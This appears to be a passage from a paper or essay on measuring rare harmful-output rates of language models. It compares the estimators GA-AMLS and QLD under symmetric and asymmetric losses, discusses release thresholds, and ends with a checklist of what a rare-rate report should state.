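With a symmetric penalty, GA-AMLS has lower loss than QLD on two models and roughly the same loss on the third. It also has lower squared log error on all three. When underestimates are penalized more heavily, QLD has lower loss on every model. At α = 2, a thousandfold underestimate has a loss of 992, while a thousandfold overestimate has a loss of 5.9. A few severe underestimates therefore add more to GA-AMLS's loss than QLD's many overestimates add to its loss, even though those overestimates are often several hundredfold. On the two larger models, nearly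 all of QLD's loss comes from one of the eight query distributions, the hexadecimal strings.

A method can score low at α = 2 without being informative. An evaluator who never ran the model and answered 10⁻⁵ for every token, the top of the benchmark's range, would never underestimate or score worse than 8.2. Under the symmetric loss, always answering 10⁻⁷ would never score worse than 16.2, which beats every average in the α = 1.5 columns. These guesses depend on knowing the benchmark's range, which a real evaluator wouldn't, and a minority of very large errors probably accounts for much of the methods' losses. Still, a comparison should include the best constant guess, as Wu and Hilton's did.

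The choice of loss also changes what an honest but uncertain evaluator should report. Suppose the evidence makes probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ equally likely. The expected number of harmful outputs in a million tries is then about 50, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and reporting that rate minimizes the expected Itakura–Saito loss. Under the squared log error, or SPB with α = 1.5, the best report is 10⁻⁶, which implies one harmful output in a million tries. The paper argues that its scaling factor creates no incentive to misstate a probability, but that holds only when the true value is fixed, not when the evaluator is unsure of it.

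Overestimates and underestimates have different consequences for a decision about releasing a model. If the limit is 10⁻⁶ and the true rate is 10⁻⁸, an estimate 400 times too high would lead to blocking a model that meets the limit. If the true rate is 10⁻⁵, an estimate 1,000 times too low would lead to approving a model that exceeds the limit tenfold. A method like QLD is safer for screening, with more compute-intensive checks for whatever it flags, while a method closer to the truth on average is better for planning and for comparing models. The paper suggests α of 1.7 to 2.2 for routine product oversight and 3 to 6 for catastrophic risks. The evaluator should fix α before seeing the results. The share of estimates more than ten times too low and the share more than ten times too high are easier to interpret than any average loss.

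### What a report of a rare rate should state

- The query, or the distribution of queries, and whether the evaluator selected it because of an earlier high estimate.
- The exact version of the target model, its temperature and other sampling settings, and the maximum output length.
- The definition of a hit, the judge and its threshold, the number of hits that people read, and the share they confirmed. For weighted hits, this should be the share by weight.
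- The method, the total number of outputs, and how many of them went into training or choosing a proposal.
- The number of hits, the effective sample size among the hits alone, and the largest weight as a share of the total.
- The rule for stopping, and whether the evaluator fixed it in advance.
- Every repeated run, including those that gave zero, with the average and the spread.
- The kinds of hit that turned up, which sampler produced each, and what share of outputs came from the target model itself.
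- The lowest rate at which the method agreed with plain sampling, and the number of hits behind each reference estimate.
- The loss used for any comparison of methods, with the results for overestimates and underestimates shown separately.
- An upper bound from plain samples alone, such as 3/n after n clean outputs, next to the estimate. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ beside an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ tells the reader how much of the claim depends on the proposal.
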